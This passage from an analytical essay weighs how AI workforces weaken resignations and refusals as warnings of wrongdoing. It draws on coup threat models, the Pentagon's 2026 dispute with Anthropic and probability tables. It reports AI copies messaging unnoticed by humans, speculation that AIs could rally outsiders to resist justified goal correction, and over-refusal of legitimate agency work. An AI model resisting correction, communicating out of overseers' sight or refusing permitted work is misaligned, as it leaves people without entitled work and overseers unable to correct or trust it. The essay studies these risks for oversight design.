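Suppose an observer thinks that 10% of organizations like this one are doing something seriously wrong. Each year, someone resigns publicly on principle in 30% of the guilty organizations and in 5% of the innocent ones, where people may object to lawful policies or misread what they see. Out of 1,000 organizations, 30 of the 100 guilty ones and 45 of the 900 innocent ones would have a public resignation. Since 30 of those 75 are guilty, seeing a resignation raises the observer's estimate of the probability that the organization is guilty from 10% to 40%.

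The absence of resignations is also slight evidence of innocence. Of the 925 organizations where nobody resigned, 70 are guilty, which lowers the observer's estimate for each of them to 7.6%. If nobody can resign, his estimate stays at 10% for all 1,000. That protects 45 innocent organizations from unfair suspicion, but it also removes his reason to suspect 30 guilty ones more than the rest.

The percentages are invented, and the result depends on resignations being six times as common in guilty organizations. If people resigned over politics as often as over wrongdoing, the observer would learn almost nothing. The observer can also learn more from the details, since some resignations, like Jacob Coxon's, cost the person a good deal of money. Even in this favorable example, 70 of the 100 guilty organizations never had a public resignation, so resignations were already a patchy warning.

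The humans who remain can still resign. Suppose an organization of 100 people replaces 90 of them with AI systems, and each remaining person's chance of resigning publicly stays the same. A public resignation then occurs in about 3.5% of guilty organizations and 0.5% of innocent ones. It raises the observer's estimate of the probability of guilt to 43%, so it is as informative as before, but it happens less than an eighth as often. The ten people who remain may also not be typical. They might be the ones who supervise the AI systems and so see the most, or the ones the leadership trusts to keep quiet.

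### Leaders who need fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a much more dangerous version of this loss. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or tell others about it. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. If such systems replaced these people and were loyal to one leader, he could seize power without persuading anybody. Strikes would lose much of their force because machines could do the strikers' work, and a small group could develop weapons without any employees "who might whistleblow".

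In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but he replaces the staff anyway. The departing officials warn the public, but the systems that replace them can't give another warning.

Forethought expects pressure on developers to make AI systems follow laws and ethical norms, especially in government, and it doesn't claim that the systems will be slavishly loyal by default. Some of the failures it fears are mundane. A military might train its systems to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first. A company's managers might reject ethical limits on an AI system that works as an engineer because the limits would slow the work down, and end up with a system that will do anything legal.

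The coup argument depends on AI far more capable than what existed in 2025. An organization can lose its internal witnesses much earlier, as soon as the people who would have noticed false reports no longer write the reports.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave and addresses the same worry. It says that illegitimate grabs for power have historically needed many hands, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of them and refuse to help. If this works, it replaces the refusals of human staff but not their testimony. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd can tell his neighbors about the order, whereas the person who gave the order may be the only one who learns that Claude refused.

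### Why AI systems cannot easily strike

People who can't leave a job sometimes get their way by stopping work together. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, asked whether AI systems could put similar pressure on the companies that run them. He took the staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 as a sign of how much influence employees can have.

He thought AI systems would have much less, even if they did comparably important work. A company facing a strike could restore the systems from backups, and the strikers would then have to win over each restored copy or rely mainly on human allies. He also thought copies had little ability to keep a goal for long and lacked a channel outside the company's control that many of them would read.

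McCluskey thought it more feasible for an AI to persuade a few well-known bloggers to publish a complaint. The AI might say that a named person at the company had lied to it, and ask readers to boycott the company until it disciplined that person. This is a form of voice, but it depends on people outside the company choosing to help. McCluskey wasn't sure this would be good, because an AI could also use it to resist a justified attempt to improve its goals.

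He later added a correction saying that he had underestimated how well copies could communicate, since a significant number of OpenAI's AIs had already been exchanging messages for a month without any human noticing when he wrote the post. This fits the agents' use of a message board in the Hugging Face attack. But the correction removes only one of the obstacles. OpenAI could still deactivate the model behind most of that attack, which no employer can do to a striking workforce.

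A private channel for AI systems to organize among themselves looks like a poor substitute for resignation, given what those agents did with theirs. A channel to responsible humans would be safer, and it would also do more for the observer who is stuck at 10%.

### Making refusals visible

The simplest version would be an automatic log of every task that a model declines, with the model's reasons, sent to someone other than the person who gave the order.

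Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue for part of this. They propose that a machine must justify refusing an order. The user can override a refusal based on law or ethics by accepting liability for the result, but can't override one based on danger to bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. A false elevator report is both illegal and dangerous to passengers, so the manager might get his report if the model cited the law, but not if it cited the danger.

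The proposal sends the justification to the user, who in the elevator office is the manager and already knows that nobody inspected the elevators. The justification would serve as a warning only if a copy also went to the city. The overrides might be more useful, at least afterwards, because each would identify a person who had knowingly accepted responsibility.

Objecting to a single order is different from giving up the job. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) ranks the ways an AI system might disobey, from a grammar checker that corrects text unasked, through a guide robot that won't lead its owner into traffic, up to a fully autonomous system. The fully autonomous system has no instructions to override, so it could disobey only by rejecting its whole mission. That is about as near to resigning as an AI system can get, but outsiders would learn of it only if someone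 told them.

Publishing every refusal wouldn't help much, because models also refuse legitimate work. Suppose that over a year a model refuses at least one task in 80% of guilty organizations and in 60% of innocent ones. Learning of a refusal raises the observer's estimate of the probability of guilt from 10% to only 13%. Suppose instead that an independent reviewer reads the log, discards the obvious mistakes, and reports a serious refusal in 60% of guilty organizations and 5% of innocent ones. One of these reports raises the estimate to 57%, and the reviewer finds twice as many guilty organizations as the observer found from resignations. Nobody knows whether a real reviewer could do this well, but in this example most of the value comes from the review.

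Mistaken refusals do occur. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found no sign that anyone had intended the refusals, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A published count of refusals would have cast suspicion on an agency that was doing its job.

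The same order shows how little a developer may be able to see. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Any warning based on that log would have to come from the government, perhaps through an inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances.

A log is also more vulnerable than a resignation, because the operator may control the log and could switch it off, but he can't make a former employee return.

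### Refusals that do not drain away

In the example of 100 staff, the chance that at least one of the five people needed for an order would refuse fell from 78% to about 55% as the objectors left. A model's disposition to refuse doesn't decline in this way. If a model objects to false reports in the spring, copies of it will still object in November, however often the manager asks.

A model that doesn't object won't start objecting later. All its copies are alike from the first day, so an AI workforce can begin with less dissent than the 100 staff had at their lowest point. How this affects refusals depends on how closely the copies' decisions match.

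| Who must carry out the order | Chance of at least one refusal |
|---|---|
| Five people, each refusing independently 26% of the time | 78% |
| Five copies of one model that refuses 26% of the time, always deciding alike | 26% |
| Five copies of a firmly objecting model that refuses 90% of the time, always deciding alike | 90% |
| Five different models, each refusing independently 26% of the time | 78% |

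The people and the copies in the first two rows refuse equally often on average, but an order has five separate chances to fail with the people and only one with the copies. An operator who read only that a model refuses 26% of wrongful orders, about the same as his employees, would not see how much easier it had become to get such an order carried out.

Correlated refusal makes an order that needs only one signature more likely to fail, the opposite of its effect on work that needs many people. If a manager can ask five people in turn, and each independently refuses 26% of the time, the chance that all five refuse is about 0.1%. In the Adams case, several prosecutors resigned, but the Justice Department still found one to sign. If five copies of a model always decide alike, asking the other four after the first refuses doesn't help the manager, and the order fails 26% of the time.

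The table simplifies how real copies behave. As the Hugging Face attack suggested, copies of one model sometimes disagree, and a manager can reword a request until one accepts it. A developer can also retrain a model to refuse less, which Bayesian Investor expects companies to do if AI systems ever use their leverage against them.

If a model won't write the reports, though, the manager has the easier option of cancelling his subscription and choosing another. This is a purge rather than a selective exit, but it may be very easy to carry out, since he needs to remove only one model and there is no departing employee to send colleagues a farewell email.

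### The dispute over military uses of Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department objected to a supplier's conditions and turned to other suppliers. The summary judgment order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California covers much of what happened and relies mainly on undisputed evidence.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws didn't anticipate. According to the U.S. District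 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. He gave them three days to agree. On February 26 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the company could not in good conscience agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and said the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

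OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that by May, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had also agreed to "any lawful use" of their AI for classified work. The second objection is therefore largely right. An operator with money and several willing suppliers could get the permission that one supplier had refused.

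It's less clear what the department gained in practice. Another company's agreement to any lawful use gives permission, but doesn't show that its model has carried out mass surveillance or autonomous killing. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

The objector here was also a company, not a model. Anthropic's two restrictions were terms in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. If an officer had asked Claude Gov to help with mass surveillance, only the model's own training could have stopped him, and we can't tell from the dispute whether it would have. The case does test whether an operator can replace a workforce whose supplier sets limits.

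### A slow and public replacement

The department found the replacement much harder to carry out than to announce. Trump allowed six months for the change. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities".

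For some months, the department depended on a model while punishing its supplier. An operator who rejects a model has to replace every copy at once, in every system that uses it, whereas an employer who loses one objector has one vacancy to fill. The supplier therefore has some leverage that a single employee lacks, but in this case it wasn't enough to save the two restrictions.

The public learned far more from this dispute than it does from most resignations. The president and the defense secretary announced their decisions on social media, and the lawsuits that followed put private emails into the court record. Retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed in support, in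 a personal capacity.

A different operator could have avoided nearly all of this. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the judge, Rita Lin, agreed that the department was free to choose one. If it had let the contract end without punishing anyone, there would have been much less to sue over. If it had insisted on "all lawful uses" before signing its first contract, it could have picked a willing supplier, and outsiders might never have heard about another supplier's objection. Lin found that the officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The publicity came from that wish and from the supplier's willingness to fight, and an elevator manager with an AI workforce will usually have neither the wish nor such a supplier.

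Some of the warning also came from people at the companies that took over the work. Lovely reports that nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. More than 600 at Google later asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. The deals went ahead. In May, Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionize, and those involved wanted every employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google wouldn't agree, they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would continue minor work but withhold anything likely to significantly improve the company's main products.

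For now, the remaining humans can still act. The people who train a model can resign over a weapons project even though the model can't, and Alex Turner later left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal. Lovely expects staff to lose this power once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Staff who could object on the models' behalf would then be in the same position as the elevator inspectors.

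### When a refusal counts against the supplier

The department had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company didn't meet one law's definition of a supply chain risk. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

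The appeals court relied partly on refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency (apparently the CDC episode) and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law doesn't require malicious intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court counted the refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since resolved them.

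The department's fear has some basis, since a model can misunderstand a situation and soldiers who depend on it can't pause a battle to argue. But this is mainly a reason to want predictable refusals. If a contract rules out two uses, the department knows in advance what it will need another tool for. That should worry a commander less than a model that might refuse any task.

The ruling could also affect which models are available. Seventeen former national security officials warned in an October brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company could honor its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". If they are right, some developers will leave out refusals that a large customer might resent. That customer would then seldom have to reject a model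 for its refusals, much as a manager known for bending rules seldom has to turn away scrupulous applicants because few apply.

The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such petitions are usually long shots but gives this one better odds than most. While the September ruling stands, the department can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain.

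### Who chooses the model

With an AI workforce, outsiders can lose a warning of wrongdoing, and the organization can lose an easy way to end up with a uniformly compliant staff. The warning depends on whether anyone outside hears about a refusal, while that kind of staff turnover depends on whether objectors disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. A model might refuse to write any false elevator reports for a year without the city ever learning that the manager had asked for one. Another might write all of them and keep a perfect log that the city can read. The city would be better informed in the second case, but its elevators would be no safer until somebody acted on the log.

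Using several models helps only if the manager can't replace a model that refuses with another. If he needs all five models in the last row of the table to cooperate, the chance that at least one refuses is 78%. If he needs only one of the five and can ask each in turn, he will almost always find one that agrees. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The Pentagon dispute shows why the first recommendation needs the second, since having many providers made it easier for the department to drop the one that objected.

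Different models may also be less independent than assumed in the table. Their developers train them on much of the same text and copy one another's methods, so five models may share a blind spot.

Suppose the city allows AI inspectors but chooses two models itself, from different developers, and requires both to approve every report. If each independently refuses a false report 26% of the time, the chance that at least one will refuse is 45%. If the manager could instead submit a report approved by either of the same two models, both would have to refuse to stop him, and the chance of that is only 7%. If the city also receives each refusal directly, it has a 45% chance of learning in the spring about the manager's first false report, before any of the three human inspectors would have resigned.
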